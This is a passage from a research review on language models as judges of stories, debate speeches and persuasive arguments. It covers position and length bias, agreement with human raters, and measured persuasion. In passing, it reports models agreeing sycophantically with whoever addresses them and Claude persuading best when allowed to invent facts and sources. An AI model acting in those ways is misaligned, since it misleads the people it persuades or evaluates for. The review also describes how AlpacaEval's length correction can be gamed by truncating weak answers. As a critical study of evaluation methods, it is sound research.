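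Agreement between different models is not a safe substitute for human judgment either. The three model judges used by Ismayilzada and colleagues agreed closely about creativity and the other qualities, with a reliability of 0.86 to 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Reliability was 0.62 to 0.90 for the two experts and 0.43 to 0.71 for the lay readers. The models were the most consistent raters, but their ratings were the furthest from the experts'. Models can also agree because they share the same errors, as they do with Tang poetry.

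### Why judge and reader differ

A comparison study can measure how far a judge's ratings differ from those of a group of readers, but explaining the difference is harder. Ismayilzada and colleagues tried to explain it with a regression, which estimates how strongly each of several features is associated with a rating when the others stay the same. The model judges' creativity scores rose with the number of different words in a story and fell as the story became less like the others. The researchers conclude that elaborate language drives the ratings of both model judges and lay readers.

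That guess is reasonable, but the data would look much the same if it were wrong. The models' stories used a wider range of words than the human ones and were more alike. If a judge preferred them for some other reason, such as their tidy endings or third-person narration, its scores would still be higher for stories with varied vocabulary and lower for unusual stories, because those features help distinguish model stories from human ones. The regression had no separate term for who wrote the story, so it could not be used to separate a preference for rich vocabulary from a preference for anything else that model stories have in common.

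The other comparisons have the same problem. Tutone and colleagues suggest that Llama favours text that resembles the patterns it has learned, but their human and model stories differed in prompt, author and style at once. Annotators found the preferred texts in WritingPreferenceBench more creative, but those texts were also longer on average, so a judge that agrees with the annotators might be responding to either creativity or length. More stories or more raters would make the estimates more precise but would not separate the causes. To separate them, a researcher has to change one thing about a single story, such as its length or the author it is attributed to, and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

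## Comparisons with human audiences: speeches and arguments

Researchers have compared model judges of persuasive text with people's ratings of how good a speech or argument is, and with changes in people's views after they read one. The judges have done much better at matching the ratings. On a set of debate speeches, some judges agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. On a forum where people say whether a reply changed their mind, the best of eight models was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap comes partly from the judges' limitations and partly from noise in the data on changed views.

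### Ratings of debate speeches

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested 23 models as judges of 631 opening speeches on topics such as genetic engineering. The speeches came from research on Project Debater, an IBM system that competed against human debaters. Transcripts of recorded speeches by expert debaters make up 152 of the 631. The other 479 came from six automatic systems, including Project Debater, a version of GPT-2, and two programs that strung together arguments written by people. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side, and the models received nearly the same instructions.

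Sternlicht and colleagues compared each judge with a single human rater by taking pairs of people who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, replacing one person with the judge, and recalculating kappa. Several judges matched the kappa between two people, and Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, exceeded it. They also calculated Kendall's tau between each judge's scores and the average of the 15 human ratings, which is much steadier than one person's rating.

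The two measures ranked the judges differently. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the larger Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau. The stronger judges tended to rank speeches as people did while giving them lower scores, which reduces kappa without affecting tau. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly on both measures, but greater size and general ability did not always produce better results. OpenAI's o3, for example, did worse than other leading models. Asking for a sentence or two of justification slightly improved the results of most of the larger judges and worsened those of some small ones.

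The low scores fell mainly on the machine-made speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the expert debaters an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges exaggerate the distance between good and bad speeches. Their other suggestion, that averaging over 15 people smooths out extreme opinions, can't explain the difference, because averaging narrows the spread of scores but doesn't change a group's mean. Someone using this judge to compare two speech-writing systems would probably rank them correctly but greatly overstate the difference between them.

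### Speeches better than those the judge was checked on

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches of up to 600 words, two for each topic, and gave them to five of the best judges. All five scored the new speeches above those of the expert debaters. Although no human rated the new speeches, Sternlicht and colleagues conclude that current models may surpass people at argumentative writing, and in one passage they state outright that models argue more effectively than human experts.

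The older speeches can't support that conclusion. The automatic systems of the time produced speeches that were either thinly argued or hard to follow. The 631 speeches make 198,765 possible pairs, and 72,808 of these (37%) contain one speech by an expert debater and one by an automatic system. A judge could get much of its correlation with human ratings by telling these two kinds of speech apart, and the data don't test whether it can compare a good human speech with a polished machine one.

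Suppose a judge adds points for clear organisation without limit, while people stop caring about it once they can follow the speech. They would agree on the older speeches, many of which were hard to follow, but disagree on GPT-4.1's, because the judge would keep rewarding organisation that no longer mattered to the audience.

There are signs that something like this happened. Sternlicht and colleagues summarised the reasons one of the judges, Llama-3.3-70B, gave for its scores, and GPT-4.1's speeches stood out as the most coherent and clear. Those speeches were written texts with paragraphs, an opening, three arguments and a summary, whereas the debaters' speeches were transcripts of people talking. The researchers acknowledge that style may have raised the scores, that a judge from the GPT-4.1 series may favour its own text, and that human raters might have disagreed. A general preference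 for machine text could also explain the verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, which self-preference can't.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best off-the-shelf judge of LitBench's human-written stories, but it did no better than chance on stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. This problem will recur as long as writing models improve faster than researchers collect new ratings, because judges will keep being used on texts better than any they were checked on. Collecting human ratings of the new texts is simple and not very expensive. Fifteen ratings for each of the 152 new speeches would have come to 2,280, about a quarter of the 9,465 that the older speeches already had.

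### Fifty pairs of arguments about plastic

*STATe-of-Thoughts* collected human verdicts on recent machine-written text. Its 288 participants each chose the more persuasive argument in 10 pairs, drawn from a pool of 50. One model, Qwen3-30B, wrote all the arguments, which supported a ban on single-use plastics. The judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, compared with 65% for a single person.

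That lead is uncertain because the study used only 50 pairs, though each received plenty of votes (about 58). The 72% figure represents 36 pairs, and with a sample this small, the judge's true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 84%. The study therefore doesn't establish that this judge beats an ordinary reader, even on this one topic.

The paper also reports that the judge matched or exceeded an individual's alignment with the other raters 84.1% of the time. This sounds more impressive than it is, because ties count in the judge's favour. If the comparison runs pair by pair, the judge falls short only when the person sides with the majority and the judge does not. Assuming that they err independently, that happens in

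0.652 × 0.28 ≈ 0.18

of cases, which would give the judge about 82%. A second person in the judge's place would fall short in 0.652 × 0.348 ≈ 0.23 of cases and so score 77%. The 84.1% is thus close to what the other two figures already imply, and it belongs next to 77% rather than 50%.

Argument length alone accounted for about 48% of the variation in the judge's scores on this topic. The judge and the readers may have agreed partly because both liked fuller arguments.

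### Replies that changed somebody's mind

Asking a model which argument is more persuasive still only produces a rating. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a delta. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected replies from 2,262 posts, choosing ones that had earned a delta without further discussion. They paired each with a randomly chosen reply to the same post that had not earned one, which gave 3,016 pairs. Eight models then read the post with one reply at a time and answered a yes-or-no question. In the main version, the prompt told the model that it was the poster and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

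Kappa between the models and the posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had succeeded, so these figures correspond to 54% and 59% accuracy. Chance variation between runs was not the main cause of the low agreement, since seven of the eight models were fairly consistent over three runs. The exception, MiniMax-M2.5, gave the same verdict all three times for only 58.5% of replies.

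The models made about the same number of mistakes but very different kinds. Chen and colleagues call GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.7 resistant, because they mostly erred by rejecting replies that had worked. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 were receptive and mostly erred by accepting replies that had failed. MiniMax-M2.5 made both mistakes equally often. The published error rates translate into these shares of replies accepted:

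| Model and role | Successful replies accepted | Failed replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the poster | 84% | 75% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as the poster | 57% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7 as the poster | 38% | 27% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as an observer | 24% | 17% |

Gemini accepted more than twice as many replies as GLM but was no better at telling successful replies from unsuccessful ones. Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell two things apart from its readiness to say yes. By a rough estimate based on this theory, both models would choose the better reply in a pair about 59% of the time. Chen and colleagues had matched pairs but never asked the models to choose between the two replies. Doing so would have removed the difference in readiness.

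The last row of the table comes from a second prompt, which asked the model to predict, as an outside observer, whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight models were more resistant under this prompt. Gemini gave the same verdict under both prompts for only 41% of replies, though its overall accuracy hardly changed. GLM, which was already resistant under the first prompt, gave the same verdict for 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster accepts the argument because it is addressed to the model directly, in line with the known tendency of language models to agree with whoever is addressing them. People tend to err the other way, thinking that others are more easily swayed than themselves. The share of replies a model judges persuasive depends so heavily on the prompt that it is useless for estimating how many people would be persuaded.

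The models also agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the posters (kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55). This is a reason for caution about GPT-4.1's debate speeches, because five judges that respond to the same things are not independent.

### What moved the posters and what moved the models

Chen and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how features of a reply related to its success with the posters and with the models. The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1.46 means a one-unit increase in the feature multiplies the odds of success by 1.46 when the other features stay the same, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%. A ratio below 1 means the odds of success fall as the feature increases.

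| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Novelty (words not in the original post) | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Confident words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06* | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03* | 0.90 |

An asterisk marks a ratio that was not statistically significant. Longer replies and replies with links persuaded both posters and models more often. The two differed most clearly on novelty. Posters were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, and models by replies that stayed close to the post. Confident wording helped slightly with posters and made almost no difference to models.

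The ratios for lists are practically the same for models and people, although models favour formatting according to the paper's abstract. The models' ratio counts as significant because that regression pooled the verdicts of eight models and so had about eight times as much data. Another reported difference comes from the study's design. Chen and colleagues found that models were especially resistant when the original post was long, with an odds ratio of 0.83 against 0.95 for people. But they had picked one successful and one failed reply for each post, so half the replies were successful however long the post was and however stubborn its author. The human ratio therefore can't show how hard it is to change the mind of someone who writes a long post.

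Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 label each reply for appeals to reason, to emotion and to credibility, such as personal experience or an expert source. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded posters 41.7% of the time and models 24.3% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that models give too little weight to emotion. This is plausible but thinly supported, because only about 60 replies (1% of the total) relied on emotion alone, and the posters' true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 54%. Most emotional appeals came with reasons. Replies that combined all three appeals did best with both audiences, persuading 57.1% of posters and 65.9% of models. Replies that combined emotion with credibility also persuaded models more often than posters (49.1% against 42.9%), and the researchers take this as a sign that models overrate credibility.

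Whether the post made a claim about facts, values or policy had no clear effect on how well models and posters agreed.

### How much one person's response can show

A delta records one person's response on one day. The poster may have read a failed reply carelessly, or been persuaded by it after more discussion, and the label would be the same. The models also had no information about the poster beyond the post, so even a perfect judge of what persuades people in general would often have been wrong about these particular people. Nobody asked a second person with the same opinion to read the same replies, so the best accuracy a human could reach on this test is unknown.

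Older data give some idea of how low such a ceiling can be. In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an early attempt to compare model scores with changes in human opinion. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words by a person or a Claude model, and rated the claim again. Each argument's score was the average change among its three readers. The researchers also tried using models in place of people, but reported, without giving a figure, that the resulting scores "did not correlate well with human judgments". They suggested that models might overrate their own arguments, agree too readily with anything they read, or lack the social understanding the task needs.

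*Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tested whether the human scores agreed, using 795 pairs of readers who had read the same argument and started from the same rating. The change in one reader's rating explained only 4.2% of the variation in the other's, a correlation of about 0.2. Predictions from three language models came close to that correlation, though all three models overestimated how much the arguments would persuade. The post concludes that the models perform about as well as could reasonably be expected.

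That standard is too low. Another reader's response is a poor predictor because so much of it is personal, and a good judge would predict the average response instead. Suppose that each reader's change is the argument's average effect plus a personal part that has nothing to do with anyone else's. The correlation ρ between two readers is then the share of the variation that comes from the argument. A judge that knew every argument's average effect would correlate with a single reader at

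√ρ = √0.2 ≈ 0.45

and with the average of three readers, which is what Anthropic used, at

√(3ρ / (1 + 2ρ)) = √(0.6 / 1.4) ≈ 0.65

A model that correlates with single readers at 0.2 may therefore be less than half as good as it could be. The true ceiling is probably somewhat lower than these figures, because both readers in each pair started from the same rating. Two people who start at 7 can't raise their rating, so their changes may look alike whatever they read.

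### Measuring persuasion with people

Researchers can also measure persuasion without a judge, by recording how far people's views move. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. They were randomly assigned to an AI model or a human who argued for the proposal, or to a control group that chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. Nobody was told whether their partner was human. Each persuader's effect is the difference in ratings from the control group, adjusted for people's initial ratings.

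Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised the average gift by 6.6p over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p.

These measurements can also show whether an effect lasts, which a rating given immediately after reading cannot. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. The effects on donations had also disappeared.

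The drawback is that this method needs many people. Even with around 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders, the estimated gap between them and the AI models had a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Testing each of the 631 debate speeches about 1,000 times would take over 600,000 readings. The method suits comparisons between a few systems, but developers who want to rank hundreds of texts will still be tempted to use a model judge.

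The AI models' advantage in these experiments does not clearly support the judges' ranking of GPT-4.1 above expert debaters. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points. GPT-4.1's speeches were about as long as those in the older collection, so they lacked the advantage in length that mattered most in the conversations. The two studies also differ in too many ways for one to settle whether the other is right.

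### Why a judge can predict ratings and miss effects

Some of the difference in results comes from the tests. The debate judges had to match the average of 15 ratings, on speeches that ranged from GPT-2's to experts'. The forum models had to match one person's response to replies from people who were all trying to persuade. An average is steadier than one person's response, and large differences in quality are easier to detect, so any judge would look better on the debate test. None of these studies compared the same judge's verdicts on the same texts with both human ratings and measured persuasive effects, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

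The text that readers rate highest can differ from the one that most changes their views. If 70 of 100 readers support a policy and 30 oppose it, a stirring speech might get a 5 from every supporter and a 2 from every opponent, for an average of 4.1, yet change nobody's view. A drier speech that answers the opponents' main worry might get a 3 from supporters and a 4 from opponents, for an average of 3.3. If it moves each opponent by 10 points, average support rises by 3 points. A judge that predicted ratings perfectly would still choose the stirring speech, which would gain a campaign no support. Readers' starting views also mattered in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The AI models' lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable, who may have had less room to move.

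Accuracy is another source of disagreement. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up. Anthropic had similarly found that the most persuasive arguments overall came from a prompt that allowed Claude to invent facts and sources. A judge that marks down false claims may therefore misjudge an argument's effect even when it assesses the argument's quality correctly. A judge with prior-belief bias would be wrong more often, since it would also mark down true claims that conflict with its prior beliefs.

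Audience ratings can still carry information about persuasive effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed and shortened the AI models' messages, people's ratings of argument strength fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and the models' persuasive effect fell as well. But these ratings came from people whose own views may have just changed, whereas a judge that reads the transcript afterwards has only the text. In the donation experiment, people rated the AI above the fundraisers on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them, and the researchers note that this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

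Researchers who study health and political messages often use people's ratings of a message instead of measuring its effects. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that this may overstate persuasion, because people give answers that look good or respond to an imagined situation. Their analysis pooled 12 comparisons between models and human persuaders and found almost no average difference (0.02 standard deviations). Two of the 12 relied on such ratings, while others measured opinion change or behavior, so the average mixes the two kinds of evidence.

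A model trained on how text affects people might be a better judge than an off-the-shelf model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes training with a reward model for persuasion, which made a small open model at least as persuasive as much larger ones, measured against a control group. This suggests that a model can learn to recognise at least some of what moves people. But it would matter which effect the model learned to predict. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-dense conversations, the kind that changes opinions most, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

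## Experiments that change the order or the length of the texts

Swapping the order of two stories doesn't change the stories, so if the verdict changes, the cause is the order or chance. Judges still often change their verdicts after a swap when the two texts are close in quality. Showing each pair in both orders removes most of the effect of order when comparing two systems over many texts. Length is harder to correct for, because removing its whole effect can also remove credit for real merit.

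### The swap test

Suppose that a judge compares 100 pairs of stories, each with one story by system X and one by system Y. It sees every pair twice, once with X's story first and once with Y's first, and gives these verdicts:

| Verdict over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| X both times | 33 |
| Y both times | 32 |
| Whichever story came first | 28 |
| Whichever story came second | 7 |

X wins 33 + 28 = 61 pairs when its stories come first and 33 + 7 = 40 when they come second. A researcher who used only one order would report a comfortable win for whichever system came first. Over both orders, X wins 101 of 200 comparisons, or 50.5%, so the judge picks the two systems about equally often.

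The judge is consistent on 65 pairs and flips on the other 35. Flips alone don't prove position bias, because a judge that tossed a coin each time would flip on half the pairs. But coin tosses would favour each position about equally often, whereas these flips went 28 to 7 in favour of the first. A split that uneven would arise by chance about once in 2,000 tries. If F is the share of pairs that go to whichever story comes first, and S the share that go to whichever comes second, the judge picks the first-shown story in

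½ + (F − S)/2 = ½ + (0.28 − 0.07)/2 = 60.5%

of all comparisons.

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of pairs, chose whichever answer came first on 30%, and chose whichever came second on 5%. Claude-v1 was consistent on only 23.8% and chose whichever answer came first on 75%. When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% and its remaining bias favored the second position. Much of its apparent position bias had been a preference for the label "Assistant A". An ordinary swap test can't separate the two biases, because the text in first place usually also gets the first label.

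### How much depends on the judge and the task

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran the swap test on 15 judges, with over 150,000 verdicts in all. They used MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Besides consistency, they calculated a score for the direction of the bias, which runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first text to 1 for one that always picks the second. These are the results for five of the judges:

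| Judge | Consistent, MT-Bench | Consistent, DevBench | Direction, MT-Bench | Direction, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 76% | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 83% | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 80% | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 89% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 23% | 0.18 | 0.75 |

GPT-4 showed almost no position bias on MT-Bench but favoured the first text on DevBench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the second. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use the result to correct its judgments on another. Judges could declare a tie on DevBench but had to pick a winner on MT-Bench.

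To check whether the flips were random, Shi and colleagues also ran some comparisons three times in the same order, at temperature 1. The strongest judges gave their most common verdict more than 95% of the time, and the researchers conclude that position bias in capable judges is not due to chance. This is broadly right, but chance explains more of the flips than the 95% figure suggests. On MT-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its most common verdict in an average of 96% of runs. When three runs disagree about two options, they split two to one, which counts as 67%. An average of 96% therefore means that about 12% of comparisons split, and that any two runs in the same order would differ about 8% of the time. Swapping the order changed 18% of this judge's verdicts, so nearly half of those flips might have happened anyway. The conclusion is much better supported for GPT-4o, because its verdicts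 were almost perfectly repeatable and it still flipped on 24% of pairs.

Consistency falls further when the judge must choose among three texts. Shi and colleagues rotated each text through every position and counted a judge as consistent only if it picked the same winner each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency fell from 82% with two texts to 67% with three, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 70% to 34%. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that models choosing among three options tend to favour the middle one.

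### Swap tests on stories and arguments

The most recent figures come from a thread on X in April, in which @LechMazur (2026) announced a benchmark where judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median model changed its choice when the order was reversed in 45% of the pairs for which it gave decisive verdicts. GPT-5.4 did so most often, at 66%. On average, the models picked the version shown first 63% of the time.

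These results are poor even compared with those of a judge that ignores the stories. If such a judge picked the first version with probability p every time, it would flip on a share p² + (1 − p)² of pairs. With p = 0.63, it would flip on 53% of pairs, not far above the median model's 45%. To flip as often as GPT-5.4 did, it would have to choose the same position about 78% of the time. But the edits were light, and many readers might have had no preference either. The benchmark therefore shows how judges behave on very similar pairs, and they would probably flip less often on unrelated stories.

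With arguments the lean can go the other way. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, gave five models 807 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. One reply in each pair had earned a delta and the other, similar in wording, had not. All five models favoured whichever reply came second:

| Judge | Correct when the successful reply came first | Correct when it came second | Average |
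|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 76% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 30% | 82% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32% | 81% | 56% |
| Gemini 2 | 47% | 77% | 62% |
| Phi-4-14B | 18% | 82% | 50% |

If the researchers had always put the successful reply second, every model would have looked like a good judge of persuasion. The averages are close to the 54% to 59% that Chen and colleagues found when models read one reply at a time, even though this test used different models and pairs. The models had less information here because Labruna and colleagues left out the original post, so they had to infer the disputed view from the replies.

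Labruna and colleagues suggest that models have learned from online discussions that a stronger argument often comes later, as a rebuttal. Four of the same five models favoured the first text when they compared answers to factual and explanatory questions, so the favoured position does seem to depend on the material. Quality alone could also explain the reversal, if the models rated the forum replies as worse than the answers. *Fragile Preferences* found that models favour the first option when all the options are good and later ones when quality is lower. A test with excellent and poor arguments on the same topics could settle this.

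### Why close pairs flip most

If a judge rates each story on a ten-point scale and adds half a point to whichever comes first, it will choose a story worth 7 over one worth 5 in either order. But if the stories are worth 7 and 6.8, the weaker one wins whenever it comes first. The bias is the same size in both cases, but it changes the result only when the stories differ in quality by less than half a point.

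Labruna and colleagues tested how the order of two answers affects which one a model chooses, using 7,609 questions in Italian. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. When the models could read a passage containing the answer, Gemini 1.5 was right 93% of the time with the correct answer first and 91% with it second. Without the passage, the figures were 77% and 61%. In a third version, neither answer was related to the question, and Gemini's gap between the two orders grew to 35 points. For all five models, the gap grew from the first version to the second and again from the second to the third. Some models favored the first answer and others the second, and Phi-4 switched between the second and third versions.

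In 2023, Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was less consistent when the comparison was close. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of pairs when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on 67.5% when comparing GPT-3.5 with the more evenly matched Claude-v1. Verdicts were consistent on 86% of mathematics and coding questions but only 42% of writing questions. Answers to writing questions contain fewer plain errors for a judge to catch, so more of the comparisons are close.

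Shi and colleagues also report that consistency rises with the difference in quality, but this follows partly from how they measured quality. They used the judge's own verdicts and counted each flipped pair as half a win for each side, so a system can reach a 90% win rate only if the judge is consistent on at least 80% of pairs. The relationship is probably real, but the experiments that vary the difficulty or the competing models are better evidence for it.

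### What averaging both orders repairs

Averaging the results from both orders cancels the effect of position if it helps X's texts in one order as much as it helps Y's in the other. Zheng and colleagues recommend declaring a winner only when the judge prefers the same text in both orders and otherwise calling a tie. Showing each pair once, in a random order, requires half as many judgments. This works over many pairs but leaves any single verdict open to position bias.

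Averaging can't recover the verdict that an unbiased judge would have given on a flipped pair. In the worked example, the score of 50.5% includes 35 pairs on which the judge gave no usable opinion. Counting these pairs tends to make systems look more alike than they are. Suppose X writes the better story in 70 of 100 pairs, but position decides the judge's verdict in 40. If the remaining 60 split in the same proportion, X wins 42 of them, and averaging gives it half of the other 40, for a total of 62. X's lead over Y shrinks from 40 points to 24, and it would shrink further with a judge that flips more often.

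A tie may also mean either that the judge detects no difference between the texts and chooses by position, or that position outweighs a difference it would otherwise recognise. *Fragile Preferences* separates these cases by classifying preferences as robust, fragile or indifferent, and finds that order can lead models to choose a strictly worse option. In a story competition, calling a tie would be fair in the first case but would deprive the better story of a win in the second.

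A more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues put three sample judgments in the prompt, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human experts stayed about the same. A judge that always prefers the longer text is perfectly consistent in the swap test, because changing the order doesn't change which text is longer.

### Adding words without adding content

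In a padding experiment, researchers make a text longer without adding anything new and ask the judge to compare the two versions. Zheng and colleagues chose 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list, then inserted the new version before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in two (8.7%).

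The padded answer is clearly no better, even without human ratings to confirm it, so this is convincing evidence of length bias in the two weaker judges. The result for GPT-4 is less informative. The test used only 23 answers, so GPT-4's true failure rate could be well above 20%, and a judge that detects a repeated list might still give a higher score to three smooth sentences where one would do. All three judges are also long out of date. *STATe-of-Thoughts* found a link between length and the scores of a more recent judge, GPT-5-mini, but the longer arguments there may have contained more reasons.

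Padding is harder to define in fiction. If a writer adds two sentences about the rain before a character opens a letter, no new event occurs, but the reader waits longer to find out what the letter says. Some readers will enjoy the suspense and others will skip ahead. A judge that prefers the longer version could be responding to the extra words or to the slower pace.

An easier experiment is to ask a model for longer or shorter answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions to chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo writes a baseline answer to each instruction and also serves as the judge, and a system's score is its win rate against the baseline. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. But a model told to give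 more detail adds information as well as words, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length as the experiment with repeated lists did.

### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues tried to calculate what the win rate would have been if the system's answers had been as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a system m, a baseline b and an instruction x, with answers z_m and z_b, the estimated probability that the judge prefers the system's answer is

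P = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( (len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

where logistic(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) turns any number into a probability, and zero into 50%. The three terms inside the brackets do the following:

- θ_m − θ_b is the system's general advantage over the baseline, whatever the instruction.
- The middle term is the effect of length. The difference in length is divided by s, its standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), and φ sets how strongly the judge responds to it for this pair of systems. The function tanh flattens large differences. It is 0.76 for one standard deviation, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three, so the first extra stretch of text counts for far more than the third.
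- In the last term, γ_x stands for how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b for how differently the two systems respond to that difficulty. It lets a system do relatively well on hard instructions and badly on easy ones.

To get the corrected score, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term, and average the remaining probabilities over all the instructions:

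corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

For example, a system might have a general advantage of −0.4 and φ = 1, and the last term might be zero for a given instruction. If the system's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the sum is −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, and the judge prefers that answer with a probability of 59%. Setting the length term to zero reduces the sum to −0.4 and the probability to 40%. The 40% is an estimate of how the judge would have responded to a shorter answer, which it was never shown, based on how its verdicts varied with length on other instructions.

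The correction made AlpacaEval harder to manipulate, though less so for some systems than the headline example suggests:

| System | Original win rate: concise | Original: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The gap between concise and detailed answers fell from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 15 to 12 for Claude 2.1. Either the regression missed part of the length bias or the detailed answers really were better.

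Dubois and colleagues also compared the scores with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous pairs of chatbot answers. With the length correction, the rank correlation over 38 systems rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). This suggests that the judge had favored longer answers more than the voters did. The voters may still have favored them somewhat, in which case the most faithful correction would reduce φ to the voters' level instead of removing the term.

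A developer could manipulate the correction by cutting a system's bad answers to a few characters and leaving its best ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict that the system would do very well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

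### When a longer text is a better one

The regression treats everything that correlates with length as a distortion, so it can remove a system's credit for better arguments even when the judge has no length bias. Suppose a judge counts only the sound reasons in an argument, and each reason takes about 100 words to explain. System A usually gives two more reasons than system B, so its arguments are about 200 words longer, and the judge prefers them 73% of the time. Because the number of reasons and the number of words rise and fall together, a regression that includes only the number of words will attribute the whole advantage to length and, apart from the flattening by tanh, give a corrected win rate of about 50%.

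Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare systems as if their answers had the same length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides what a judge rewards into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in an answer, which depends on length. Its experiments indicate that length affects verdicts through the amount of information. If so, much of what people call length bias is a preference for more informative answers. Whether that preference is a fault depends on what the reader wanted, since someone who asked for a short poem, for example, has no use for the extra information.

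LitBench, which Fein and colleagues balanced for length, raises the same issue. Even if Reddit readers like longer stories because there is more to enjoy in them, a judge that shares this preference will not score higher for it on the balanced test.

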